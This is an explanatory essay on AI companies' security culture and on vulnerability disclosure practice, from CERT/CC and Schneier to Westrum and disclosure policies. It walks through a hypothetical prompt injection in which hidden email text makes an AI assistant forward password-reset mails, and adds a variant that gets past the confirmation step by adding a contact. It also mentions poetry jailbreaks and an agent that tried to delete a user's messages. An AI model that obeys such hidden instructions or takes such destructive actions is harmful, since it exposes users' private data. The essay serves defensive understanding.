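# How AI product companies respond to security criticism, and how to judge their security culture

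## Who criticises an AI company's security, and how reporting normally works

Researchers, customers, reporters and employees regularly claim that companies selling AI products, or the products themselves, are insecure. Most of these claims concern a vulnerability, which is a weakness that lets someone do what a system's security rules are meant to prevent. Over nearly forty years, the software industry has developed practices for how outsiders should report vulnerabilities and how the maker should respond. AI companies have adopted these practices, which suit some of their problems better than others.

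A vulnerability does not in itself discredit a company. CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988, treats flaws as an unsurprising fact about all software. Companies differ much more in how they respond to reports of flaws than in whether they have them.

### One flaw, from discovery to advisory

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that reads a customer's inbox, summarises new mail and can send replies. The language model inside it can reach the mailbox only through other software. The security engineer Eric Rescorla explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) that such a model outputs specially structured text that names a tool ("search mail", "send mail"). Ordinary software around the model then runs the tool and returns the result to the model, without notifying the user.

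An attacker sends the customer an email with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find the latest password-reset emails and forward them to a given address. When the customer asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the model processes the hidden instruction along with everything else and calls the send tool.

Security people call this prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads. The message crossed a trust boundary, which separates input a system may act on from input it must treat as possibly hostile, and nothing enforced that boundary. In a jailbreak, the user types the hostile input, hoping to make the model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The user is then working against the developer, whereas in the email case a stranger attacks the user.

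A researcher who notices the flaw could choose full disclosure, which means publishing the details whether or not a fix exists, or coordinated disclosure, which means reporting it privately first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. She looks for the company's disclosure policy, its published rules for reporting vulnerabilities. The policy may offer a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for valid reports, and a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules.

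Someone who finds a flaw writes up the steps to reproduce it and sends them to the company. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. An analyst at the company starts with triage, the first sorting of reports into valid, invalid, urgent and out of scope. Many models respond differently to the same input, so the attack works in only three of his ten attempts, and a careless analyst would have closed the report after the first failure.

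The engineers decide that the wrapper will ask the customer to confirm before it sends anything to a new address, and the researcher checks that this blocks her attack. The company obtains a CVE, a public identifier that lets customers track the vulnerability, and publishes a security advisory, which describes the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. If the assistant runs on the company's own servers, the company installs the fix itself; if customers run it, each of them must update. The company might also leave the confirmation step as a setting for customers to switch on, and call this shared responsibility, meaning that vendor and customer divide the security duties between them.

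CERT/CC reduces the process to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should I do about this, and who else needs to know? The case ends when no further action is needed and everyone who needs to know has been told.

Flaws in AI models are harder to fix completely. Correcting the code behind an ordinary software bug removes the bug, but the confirmation step in the example leaves the model as easy to trick as before and only limits what a successful attack can do. Rescorla says that nobody knows how to secure such agents completely, and that current best practice is to assume the model will misbehave and contain the damage. "Fixed" in an AI company's advisory can therefore mean less than customers think.

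### Three things a critic may mean

The email flaw is in the product, but a critic who calls an AI company insecure may instead mean that it guards its own systems badly. The main target in those systems is the model weights, which RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes as the learnable parameters that encode an AI's core intelligence. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The RAND study identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and defines five levels of protection, according to a summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. Later work by RAND covers the algorithmic insights behind a model, which are harder to contain. A company can restrict weights to a few servers, but the insights are also in documents, in code and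 in people's memories, and someone can reveal them in conversation.

Outsiders can rarely check claims about how well a company protects its model weights, because trying to steal the weights as a test would be a crime. The evidence tends to come from employees or from a break-in.

The third complaint is that a company's AI agents damage other people's systems, which can happen without an attacker. Rescorla classes such cases under "safety", his term for failures in which nobody is malicious, and mentions a Meta employee whose agent tried to delete all her messages. The messages were her own, but an agent with the same defect and wider network access could do the same to a stranger's server. The reporting process fits such cases badly because it is designed for someone who has found a weakness in a product. The stranger may not know whose agent did the damage, let alone where that company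 takes reports.

Responding well to one criticism doesn't resolve the others. A company can fix the email assistant in a day and still keep its model weights where hundreds of staff could copy them. Similarly, a clean audit of its data centres is not evidence that the assistant resists hidden instructions.

### The critics and what they want

Independent researchers usually want the flaw fixed, credit for finding it, an assurance that nobody will sue them, and sometimes money. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) admitted that publishing a vulnerability "is a play for publicity". He was harder on security firms, which often sell a remedy for the problem they announce, and said he was tired of companies that publish flaws to push a product. But he added that a self-interested motive does not make the information bad. That seems right, so a company can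 reasonably try to reproduce the attack first and consider the reporter's motives afterwards, if at all. CERT/CC likewise advises vendors to presume that anyone who reports a problem means well.

Academics want results that hold beyond one product. Rescorla cites researchers who jailbroke various models by rewriting forbidden requests as poetry. A finding like that involves more than one vendor and can't be fixed by patching a single version, so it fits poorly into a reporting process built around one product and one fix.

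Customers want to know whether they are exposed and what they need to do right away. Employees see what outsiders cannot, including how the company actually protects its model weights, but they risk their jobs by talking. Journalists want a story they can verify, and their interest can make a company handle a report sooner than its severity would. Regulators want to know whether the company broke the law or misled its customers, and they can demand documents. CERT/CC's scheme has roles for the finder of a flaw, the reporter, the vendor, the coordinator and the "deployer" who installs the fix, but an engineer who thinks her employer stores its weights carelessly does not fit neatly into any of them.

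### From threats to coordinated disclosure

In the early years of computing, people who found flaws told the vendor privately and waited. After 1988 they could tell CERT, which verified the report, alerted the vendor and published once a fix existed. By Schneier's account, this gave vendors no reason to hurry. Many flaws stayed open for years, and some vendors threatened or smeared the people who found them. Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure and posted the details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Vendors then began to patch the flaws.

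In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy". He pointed to Code Red, Nimda and other malicious programs released after researchers had demonstrated the flaws they exploited. Schneier partly agreed. He thought it irresponsible to hand out easy-to-use attack tools, and favoured giving vendors a few weeks' notice and then publishing as promised.

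Schneier was a partisan, but economists have studied the same question, and Anderson and Moore survey the results in *Information Security Economics*. Rescorla argued in 2004 that when software has a great many hidden flaws, removing one barely changes an attacker's chances of finding another. On this argument, disclosure does more harm than good unless others would soon rediscover the same flaw. Andy Ozment then found that people do rediscover flaws in FreeBSD, a free operating system. Ashish Arora and colleagues found that public disclosure made vendors fix flaws faster, and that attacks rose at first while reported vulnerabilities declined over time. Publication therefore does put useful pressure on vendors, but it exposes some users to attack in the meantime.

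Microsoft changed course, at least on paper, within months of Culp's essay. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates sent all full-time staff a memo on "Trustworthy Computing", telling them to choose security whenever it competed with new features. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed it in full with a sceptical introduction, which noted that Gates's example of good work, a change to the Outlook email program, had come only after years of public humiliation. Schneier (2002), in *Results, Not Resolutions*, replied that a company has to earn trust and that progress towards it is hard to measure. Ten years later, Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing at 10* credited the memo with a change of culture and with the Security Development Lifecycle, a process for catching flaws while developers are still writing the software. Microsoft did introduce that process, but the change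 of culture is its own claim.

In July 2005, by contrast, Cisco tried to stop a talk about flaws in its routers, which carried much of the internet's traffic. Michael Lynn, a researcher at Internet Security Systems (ISS), was due to explain at the Black Hat conference how attackers could take control of the routers. eWeek's *Cisco Suit Settled but Debate Rages* (2005) reported that both companies withdrew their support at the last moment, to give Cisco more time to address the flaws, and that Cisco's representatives ripped about 20 pages out of the conference materials. Lynn resigned from ISS and gave the talk anyway. The companies sued him and Black Hat for copyright infringement, misappropriation of trade secrets and breach of contract. The parties settled within days, and Lynn agreed to hand over his materials and stop discussing the work.

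Cisco had a point when it said that Lynn had revealed no new vulnerability. SANS Internet Storm Center's *More Cisco/Blackhat* (2005) agreed that he had shown how to exploit known flaws better, though this could make attacks easier to write. But the argument did little to persuade critics who had watched Cisco destroy the slides. In *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher*, Schneier (2005) wrote, "Now it doesn't matter what they say—we won't believe them." Copies of the presentation were online within days.

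By then many vendors and researchers had adopted "responsible disclosure", under which the researcher tells the vendor about a flaw and allows time to fix it before publishing. The name annoyed people because it implied that anyone who did otherwise was irresponsible. Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) replaced "responsible" with "coordinated" and said that responsibility lay with vendors as well as finders. Microsoft admitted that little else had changed, though it accepted earlier publication, in coordination with the vendor, when attacks were already under way.

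In an essay defending full disclosure, Schneier argued that reporting flaws privately to vendors works only while public disclosure remains a threat. By December 2011 he thought the "uneasy truce" between researchers and vendors was breaking down. In *Recent Developments in Full Disclosure*, he passed on one explanation from the journalist Robert Lemos, which was that researchers had moved on to phone companies and makers of embedded devices, and these companies did not know the history and reacted viscerally. Young AI companies may well be repeating the pattern. They also face a new strain because AI now finds flaws faster than vendors repair them, as Melissa Hathaway describes in an article whose abstract appears in Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026).

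### Why buyers cannot see security

Customers usually can't tell which product is safer, so they can't settle these disputes by buying it. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* borrows an explanation from the economist George Akerlof. In his example, a town has 100 good used cars for sale, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Sellers know which is which but buyers don't, so a buyer facing even odds offers $2,000. No owner of a good car sells at that price, so only bad cars come to market, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a software vendor that spends heavily on security cannot recover the cost, while a rival that ships first may win the market.

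Certification can be less reliable when the vendor pays for it. Anderson noted that under the US government's old Orange Book scheme, the government evaluated the products it would rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor pays, and so has a motive to choose the most lenient evaluator. He had worked on about six disputed cases, and the scheme had not satisfied him in any of them. This sample is small and includes only disputes, but the vendor's incentive is clear.

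The used-car story assumes that the seller knows the car's quality. Anderson and Moore concede that security can be "even worse than a lemons market", because the vendor may not know how secure its software is. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) went further, arguing that sellers know as little as buyers. It cited a survey in which nearly all companies rated their security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely.

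AI products seem to have both problems. Like the used-car seller, a company knows far more than its customers about how it guards its weights. But neither the company nor its customers know how its email assistant will handle next month's hidden instructions, since a model that behaves well in testing can still misbehave on slightly different input. In both cases, outside criticism gives buyers information they would otherwise lack. Schneier made this argument against Cisco, saying that a company that can suppress reports about its products leaves customers to buy without that information and loses its own incentive to improve.

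### Security culture and lists of controls

A control is a specific measure that an auditor can check, such as a login token, a second person reviewing code, or an address for vulnerability reports. Security culture is the shared habits and assumptions that determine how an organisation responds to bad news about its security. Computer Weekly quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as describing a "collective understanding of what is normal and valued in the workplace" with regard to cyber security.

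Two companies might sell the same email assistant with identical controls, and each might receive a researcher's report the day before a big launch. At one, the engineer who reads it raises the alarm because managers there have thanked people for doing so before. At the other, the engineer remembers a colleague who was blamed for a late release, and closes the report as "expected model behaviour". An auditor would find the same reporting address and written policy at both companies.

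One of the six principles in the NCSC's *The cyber security culture iceberg* (2025) is that people feel able to report problems without fear of repercussions. The agency wrote the principles for organisations in general and had everyday matters such as phishing and passwords in mind, so applying them to how an AI vendor handles outside critics takes some extrapolation. Kate R, the NCSC's sociotechnical lead, also concedes in *Creating the right organisational culture for cyber security* that the profession is still learning how to approach culture.

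Security culture differs from a security mindset and from performative security. A security mindset is the habit of asking how a system's assumptions could fail under attack, as well as how it works when people use it as intended. An engineer can have one even if her company ignores her. Performative security consists of measures a company keeps for appearance, such as a reporting address that nobody monitors. Removing them would change the company's image more than its exposure to attack.

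## Why companies treat critics as opponents or security as public relations

A company can end up with a reporting address that nobody monitors without anyone meaning to deceive. Its managers can also treat an honest researcher as an enemy while sincerely believing that they care about security. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, described both failures in two fictional dialogues in November 2017. In them, a security professional called Coral talks to Amber, a philanthropist and investor who keeps hoping that the problem is easier than Coral thinks. The dialogues include no data, so their argument needs testing.

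### Ordinary paranoia and security mindset

"It never happened in our testing" is a weak reply to a security researcher, because an attacker may quickly find a flaw that random testing would miss. In MIRI's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Amber at first doubts that security needs special skills, since programmers already try to stop their programs from misbehaving. Coral replies that a program that accepts one kilobyte of input can receive about 10^2400 different inputs. Suppose 10^100 of them make it misbehave. A computer trying a billion random inputs a second would not hit one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program can choose inputs deliberately and may find one quickly.

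Yudkowsky then divides the security mindset into two halves. The easier one, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is to imagine attacks and block each one. The harder one is to look for the assumptions that a system's safety depends on and remove as many as possible.

His example is the file in which a computer keeps its users' passwords. An ordinarily paranoid programmer imagines a thief reading the file, so he encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. If that seems weak, he can encrypt that key and hide another, and continue until he has seven. Coral objects that a thief who can read the disk will probably get all seven keys the same way. Instead of the passwords, she would store a one-way hash of each, a scrambled version that nobody can readily unscramble. When a user logs in, the computer scrambles what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. Coral would still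 stop outsiders from reading the file, but the secrecy of the passwords would no longer depend on that.

In *Security Mindset*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, abramdemski distinguishes patching holes from designing a secure system. A team can keep finding and patching holes forever without having any good reason to think its system is secure. A secure design needs a positive argument that rests on few assumptions, each close to certain.

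An ordinarily paranoid engineer working on the email assistant would filter out white text on a white background. An attacker could then use tiny grey text or an attachment. Filtering works only if the company can recognise every hostile instruction. Asking the customer to confirm before the assistant sends anything to a new address removes that requirement, but it works only if the addresses already in the customer's contacts are safe. If a hidden instruction can make the assistant add a contact, the attacker can add his own address, and the assistant will then send email to it without asking the customer.

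Adding a contact looks harmless, and many engineers would leave it alone. *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a 2008 essay published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes companies that sent customers email from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Someone registered the domain and began to receive the replies and bounced messages, some of which included bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The companies could have worked out in advance which replies might be dangerous, but the essay recommends avoiding such failures without first working out the danger, because this protects people who aren't clever enough to foresee the attack.

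Coral suggests writing down why you believe the system is safe, using only factual statements, though she doubts the exercise will work. "Nobody can guess the password" doesn't qualify because it only states the hoped-for result. "Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy" and "no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses" both qualify. If both are true and the passwords are random, an attacker's chance of guessing a password is below one in a thousand, since 50 bits allow about 1.1 quadrillion possibilities. The limit on guesses depends on other facts the engineer can check, such as how long the system makes people wait between attempts.

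A vulnerability report is useful to someone who has written down their beliefs about a product's security, even when the attack seems unlikely, because it shows that a particular belief was false. A manager who never wrote those beliefs down has nothing specific to correct, so he mostly takes the report as a stranger's opinion that his product is bad.

### Mr Topaz and the banned passwords

In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build drones that buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. She worries that someone could trick the drones into handing over money. Mr Topaz, who runs the company, has told her that of course they won't program the drones to give money to just anyone. Coral considers this reply close to proof that the project is hopeless, because Topaz has only described what he intends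 the drones to do, which won't stop a thief from tricking them.

Amber still wants Coral to advise him, but with conditions. Coral shouldn't be harsh or suggest that the problems are serious, because press stories about armies of evil drones have annoyed him. She should avoid strange edge cases, which he finds silly, and start with advice that takes little work to follow, because he is afraid that a competitor will reach the market first. These conditions leave Coral with almost nothing useful to tell him. Security engineers in real companies may recognise this kind of briefing, which is an early sign of trouble. Other early signs are that the discussion moves quickly from the attack to the critic's tone or credentials, and that managers answer a demonstrated failure by repeating what the product is supposed to do.

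Topaz never speaks in the dialogue. Coral has only Amber's account of him and admits that the account could be wrong, though her verdict sounds more certain.

Amber then wonders whether her venture-capitalist friends could fund a safer rival. Coral expects them to choose a founder who looks serious, talks at length about cybersecurity, and promises that his system will reject over nine thousand common passwords. He would show thirty-six of them on a slide, and the investors would all be impressed when one of them noticed his own password there. This founder would want to hear from Coral even less than Topaz does, because she might spoil his pitch.

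Blocking common passwords is a reasonable precaution, as Coral agrees, but it stops only one easily imagined attack, and the founder presents it as evidence that the whole system is secure. He may sincerely believe this. Coral points to websites that require a capital letter, a number and a punctuation mark, and so accept "Password1!" while rejecting a longer, stronger phrase. Both the customers and the people who run the website take the inconvenience as a sign of care. Early signs of this failure are that a company describes its security measures by their number or cost, and that its spokesman can't name the attack a measure stops.

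The same person can make both mistakes, treating critics as opponents and security as public relations. When the press began to speculate about rogue drones, Topaz told his investors that he was very concerned about drone safety and had discussed it over many lunches. According to Amber, people at the company spent a lot of those lunches complaining about regulation.

### How strong is the argument?

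Coral's case against both founders rests on roughly these premises:

1. A new kind of system that attackers will target needs someone with a security mindset, because there are no established practices to copy.
2. This mindset is rare, and neither intelligence nor programming skill guarantees it.
3. People who lack it cannot reliably recognise it in others, so they hire whoever sounds convincing.
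4. An adviser without authority fails. She has to win an argument over every measure, and runs out of goodwill before she runs out of measures.
5. Nobody can add security at the end, and building it in takes longer, so a careless rival ships first.

Coral concludes that criticism will hardly help a project with the wrong person in charge. She puts the odds against Topaz at a million to one. Good advice might make his odds five times better, which would still leave them at 200,000 to one against. The same improvement would raise a project's chance of success from 15% to about 47%. This is the "logistic success curve" of the title, and it suggests that advice most helps companies that are already fairly competent. But the million-to-one figure is Coral's guess, and nobody could have enough experience of similar cases to justify it.

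The claim about rare talent has the weakest support. Coral relies on professional experience, and Yudkowsky quotes Schneier's opinion, from *The Security Mindset*, that a security mindset is much harder to teach than technical knowledge. But Schneier then praises a University of Washington course that was trying to teach it. One student collected her car from a dealership by giving only her surname, and then worked out how a thief could do the same. Schneier adds that anyone can practise by looking at things from an attacker's point of view. Several readers who commented on CITP's essay thought that good engineers already reason this way. Nobody in these exchanges measured the skill before and after training.

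Coral also allows that some people may be able to think like an attacker but have what she calls an "instinctive political off-switch". That seems to explain many companies better than a lack of talent does. An engineer who enjoys breaking other firms' products may find it very hard to imagine a flaw in the one her bonus depends on. The argument doesn't depend on the claim about talent anyway. It requires only that the people in charge don't currently think like attackers, and they have less of an excuse if they could learn to.

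Coral credits the investor Paul Graham with the observation that chief executives without taste in design can't tell which designers have it. Security offers a partial way round this problem, because a chief executive who can't judge a system's design can still watch a researcher read his email. A working attack is evidence that a non-expert can understand, which makes outside critics especially valuable to leaders who couldn't have picked the right adviser. But if a hired tester fails to break in, the system may be strong or the tester may be weak, and the chief executive again has to judge an expert's ability.

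Coral also overstates the problem with adding security late. She says that every part of an exposed system has to be robust, but the Qubes operating system is designed to run programs in isolated compartments, so that security depends mainly on the software that keeps the compartments apart. Rescorla similarly advises assuming that an AI model will misbehave and containing the damage. The assistant's confirmation step was added late, but it still stopped the original attack.

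### When postponing security is reasonable

Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, also gave the best-known advice on the other side. *What I Did this Summer* (Graham, 2005) reports on the first eight companies it funded. He and his partners told the founders to ignore "heavy-duty security" at first, along with large numbers of users and foreign languages. He argued that a first version is mainly for finding out what people want, after which the founders will rewrite it. Adding these things later is a pain, but he thought it a bigger pain to build something too rigid to change. In a footnote, he limited the advice to defences against "truly determined attackers", so he wasn't telling founders to ignore basic security.

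Yudkowsky concedes much of this. In MIRI's dialogue, Coral says that fixing bugs as they appear is "not even the wrong decision" for some software. Such software must not connect to the internet, handle money, hold valuable data or be able to injure anyone, and it must have too few users for one to turn hostile. She also asks whether the drones carry so little cash that the company could repay every customer after a bad day, with paper receipts that someone checks each evening. They don't, but a founder could use the same reasoning to justify delaying security work, by limiting what an attacker could take and making sure someone would notice an attack quickly.

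An AI email assistant meets these conditions while it is a prototype running on invented mail, but fails nearly all of them as soon as its first real customer connects a mailbox, because the mail is private and any stranger can send messages to it. The company's age matters much less than what the product can access. Graham and Coral also disagree about planning less than they seem to. Coral accepts that any security plan will turn out to be wrong, but wants one anyway so that the company notices which of its beliefs has failed. A founder can put off the security work and still write a page on what would make it urgent.

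Another objection is that these lessons come from a biased sample of examples. People tell the story of a company that brushed off a critic and then suffered a break-in, but not of one that was never attacked or whose critic was wrong. Coral's evidence has this weakness. She points to an insecure internet and silly password rules, which prove that bad security is common but not that people like Topaz always fail. PayPal is a counterexample, since its founders did not expect fraud to be a central problem, yet the company succeeded largely because it learned to fight it.

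PayPal, however, could see the fraud in its accounts. A company whose assistant leaks a customer's mail may not notice until somebody tells it, so it depends on listening to reports to learn of the problem. Because of the selection problem, nobody knows how often dismissing a critic ends badly. A reader can ask whether a particular company shows the pattern, but can't infer from the famous cases that the company is heading for a disaster.

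### One report in three cultures

Yudkowsky attributes nearly everything to the person in charge. The sociologist Ron Westrum, whose work drew on aviation and medicine, studied how information moves through an organisation. He thought that leaders show by what they reward and punish whether they care most about their own power, about rules and departments, or about the organisation's task, and that employees quickly learn to pass on information accordingly. He called the resulting cultures pathological, bureaucratic and generative. In the table that Geraghty reproduces in *Westrum's Organisational Cultural Typologies*, people who bring bad news are "shot" in a pathological culture, and failure leads to scapegoating. They are neglected in a bureaucratic culture, where failure leads to justice, and trained in a generative one, where it leads to inquiry.

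Westrum also listed six responses to a sign of trouble, which the consultancy Excella summarises. They range from suppression (stopping or harming the messenger) to inquiry (looking for root causes). An invented case shows how they differ. On a Tuesday, a researcher reports that a hidden instruction can make a company's email assistant add an attacker to the customer's contacts and then email him without confirmation. The company is due to launch the product with a large bank on Thursday.

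In the pathological company, the head of product asks who has been talking to the researcher and why she came forward this week. When a junior engineer reproduces the attack and describes it in the team's chat, his manager tells him to delete the message and takes him off the launch. The other engineers notice, and the next one to find a flaw doesn't report it.

Nobody in the bureaucratic company is angry, but the security team decides that dealing with outside contacts is another department's job. That department's form requires a version number that the researcher can't supply. Her report sits in a queue where nobody who could act on it will read it, which Westrum called encapsulation. When she publishes, the press office puts the finding "in context" by pointing out that few customers use the feature. Engineers then block the exact wording of her hidden instruction, a local fix that a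 slightly different wording would get past.

In the generative company, the analyst who reads the report takes it directly to the people preparing the launch. They switch off the assistant's ability to add contacts and tell the bank why. Over the next week, they look for every other action that could change which addresses the assistant trusts, and find that it can also edit mail-forwarding rules. Westrum would call this a global fix. The inquiry begins when somebody asks why nobody had written down the assumption about contacts, and the junior engineer is given the job of listing the other assumptions.

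Westrum gives a real example of inquiry. In 1999, Sturdy Memorial Hospital in Massachusetts found that two pathologists had misread 20 of 279 prostate biopsies. It announced that consultants would check about 6,000 more, informed the state authorities and sent 88,000 letters to patients. The hospital later reported no measurable loss of work or income. A hospital that lost patients after a similar disclosure would have been less likely to publicize the loss.

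He thought that organisations usually had a bureaucratic culture, and that leaders made the most difference at the extremes. If so, most researchers who get no answer have met with neglect rather than hostility, but an attacker who finds the same flaw can exploit it in either case.

Westrum acknowledged that case studies supported his scheme better than systematic tests did. Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital departments and found that the most open reported about ten times as many errors as the least open. Open departments probably didn't make ten times as many mistakes, so a low count of reported problems can be a bad sign, including when a company boasts of having few vulnerabilities. Other researchers linked cooperation in intensive care to lower mortality in one study, but a follow-up failed to confirm the link.

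DORA, a research programme that surveys people about how they build and run software, provides more direct evidence. It asked about both Westrum's cultures and security, and its *2022 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* found that culture predicted a company's security practices better than any technical factor. High-trust, low-blame cultures were 1.6 times as likely as low-trust, high-blame ones to adopt more new security practices than average. Respondents described their own workplaces, so people who like their employer may have rated both its culture and its security highly. The practices mostly concerned how teams protect software while building it, and DORA did not ask how companies treat outside critics. The result fits Westrum's theory but does not show that a better culture causes better security.

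### Why measures lose contact with the work

Westrum's theory deals with bad news that fails to reach the right person, but it doesn't explain why a company would create a security programme and then not use it. Meyer and Rowan (1977) offered a general explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt offices, policies and procedures partly because everyone expects a proper organisation to have them. Having them brings legitimacy, money and protection from charges of negligence, whether or not they help with the work.

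But the expected procedures often get in the way of the work, so organisations let what they do differ from what they formally require. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. Managers keep the formal structure, leave employees to get things done informally, and avoid measuring results. In their examples, hospitals try to ignore cure rates and schools play down measures of learning. An AI company might similarly report how many staff completed security training but never ask whether any of them could spot a prompt injection.

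Meyer and Rowan expected organizations to rely on ceremony most where outsiders find the product hard to judge. Customers who can easily evaluate what they buy gain the right to inspect it, and efficiency then matters more. Buyers can't see how secure an AI product is, which puts security close to the ceremonial end of this range. Meyer and Rowan also say that accrediting agencies and boards of trustees tend to accept credentials at face value, because inspection is troublesome for them too.

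Their theory also connects performative security with hostility to critics. A decoupled organisation relies on the assumption that everybody is competent and acts in good faith. Inspection challenges that assumption in public, so the organisation minimises inspection or turns it into a ritual. A vulnerability report is an uninvited inspection. A company with working defences learns about one flaw from it, but a company whose defences are mainly for display risks having all of them questioned. The second company therefore has more reason to attack the researcher, as the founder with the password slide had reason to keep Coral away from his investors.

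Meyer and Rowan argued for this with reasoning and examples from schools, hospitals and government, but did not test it. They also refused to call such confidence fraudulent, since it may lead people to work harder behind the scenes. A new company's disclosure policy can start as a copy of other companies' policies and begin to work once an engineer starts answering the security reports.

Schneier's term "security theater" covers measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. He has defended some of these measures, such as the electronic bracelets that hospitals put on newborn babies to prevent abductions. Abductions are very rare, but he thought the bracelets worthwhile partly because they calm parents who are more afraid than they need to be. This defence works only when people are more frightened than the risk warrants. Customers who connect their mailbox to an AI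 assistant may well be less frightened than they should be, and reassuring them would then make them easier to harm. Schneier argued from examples like the bracelets, which show that such measures exist but not how common they are.

Real defences can decay as well. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, a flight that killed its seven astronauts. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. As shuttles kept returning safely, engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, nobody had to break the rules, because the group's idea of what was normal had shifted.

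AI products are prone to this because no model resists every attack, so a company has to tolerate some failures. Suppose hidden instructions fool the email assistant once in 200 tests. The company launches it, and nobody complains. The next model fails once in 50 tests, which seems close enough, and the one after that fails once in 20. The company has now accepted a failure rate of one in 20 without ever deciding to. The early sign is that the company changes its limit after seeing the test result. Vaughan's evidence is a detailed history of one decision, chosen because it ended in disaster, so it shows how this drift can happen but is little help in estimating how often it does.

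### What would change if no outsider were looking?

Two questions help determine whether a security measure is performative. Would the company keep paying for it if customers, investors, auditors and reporters could no longer see it? If the company dropped it, what could an attacker do the next day that they can't do now?

The confirmation step passes the test because removing it would again let a stranger have the assistant forward password-reset emails. A sensible company would keep it even if no customer had ever heard of it. The reporting address that nobody monitors fails because removing it would not help an attacker. The list of nine thousand banned passwords stops some guesses, so the company should keep it, but the slide about it in the investor presentation is performative.

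A company's security work should be judged by its effect rather than its motive. Some companies pay for a yearly break-in test only because a large customer demands it. If the testers find real holes and engineers close them, the test improves security. But it will probably become a formality once the customer stops reading the results.

A disclosure policy exists for outsiders and must be visible to them, so judging it requires a slightly different question, namely what happens after a report arrives. If an engineer can name a recent report that changed the product, the policy is working. It probably isn't working if the only person who can describe the programme is in marketing.

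## Opening a channel for outside reports

A vulnerability report can improve a product only if it reaches someone at the company. In a 2018 HackerOne survey of 1,698 hackers, almost a quarter said they had been unable to disclose a flaw because the company had no disclosure policy, according to Carly Page's *25 per cent of hackers don't report bugs* (2018). HackerOne had a commercial interest in that result because it runs bug bounties for other companies, which give hackers a way to report flaws.

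Big companies have since improved. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (Neef, Schlunke and Hennig, 2025) found that the proportion of the 40 companies in Germany's main share index with a disclosure programme rose from 50% in 2023 to over 90% in 2025. Only a fifth of the companies answered the study's questionnaire. Some of them said that new EU law had pushed them to act, and some complained about short staffing and reports of uneven quality.

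### What to put in the policy

The contact should be where researchers will look for it. Since 2022, an internet standard has specified a small text file, security.txt, at a fixed place on a company's website. It must contain a contact and an expiry date. Anthropic's file links to a reporting form and a policy, and expires at the end of 2026. In November 2025, OpenAI's file listed a bounty page, an email address and an encryption key, but no expiry date. If a company publishes no contact, researchers have to guess. Neef and colleagues had to guess for their own survey, and wrote to "security@" followed by the company's domain. At a minimum, a company should make sure that this mailbox exists and that an engineer reads it.

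The scope lists the products that researchers may test and the flaws the company wants to hear about. Without one, researchers waste their own time and the company's. Neef and colleagues cite a study of bounty programmes in which many rejected reports were out of scope or false alarms, probably because the researchers couldn't tell what the company counted as a bug. For the email assistant, a useful entry would be "text in a message makes the assistant send, change or reveal something the customer did not ask for", rather than something as vague as "AI issues".

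Testing rules protect other customers. The researcher should send hidden instructions only to mailboxes she controls, and stop as soon as she sees anyone else's data. Anthropic permits only what is "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. People in Anthropic's bounty programme must also register test accounts with a HackerOne email address, which helps the company tell them apart from attackers. Without rules, researchers may avoid testing out of caution or carelessly experiment on real customers.

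A company should also give a specific time by which it will reply, not just promise to reply "as soon as possible." Otherwise, a researcher who hears nothing for three weeks can't tell whether the team is busy or nobody has read her report, and she may publish it to find out.

A company doesn't have to pay for reports, but it has to state whether it does. Otherwise a researcher may expect money, ask for it after sending her report, and look like an extortionist to a manager who has never dealt with a security researcher. A company that pays also needs to explain the amounts. In 2024 OpenAI kept the right to lower a reward at its sole discretion, but promised the researcher a detailed explanation.

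Publication rules should set a date for publication. Without one, the company can postpone a fix indefinitely while the researcher waits, as vendors did before full disclosure. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's terms support researchers' right to publish and ask them to coordinate the timing. Its separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires a non-disclosure agreement. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) reports that some AI researchers have been told to redact parts of their findings. Researchers should know about such conditions before they start work.

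### What 264 AI vendors have published

The best evidence on AI companies' policies comes from Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They took nine lists of AI products from the analyst firm Gartner and merged the duplicates, which left 264 vendors. For each vendor, they searched security.txt files, bounty platforms, the web and the vendor's own site. They found 168 policy documents and divided each into up to 15 elements, such as scope and safe harbor. They then did a detailed analysis of the 48 vendors that mentioned AI flaws, which covered 205 changes to those vendors' policies since 2018.

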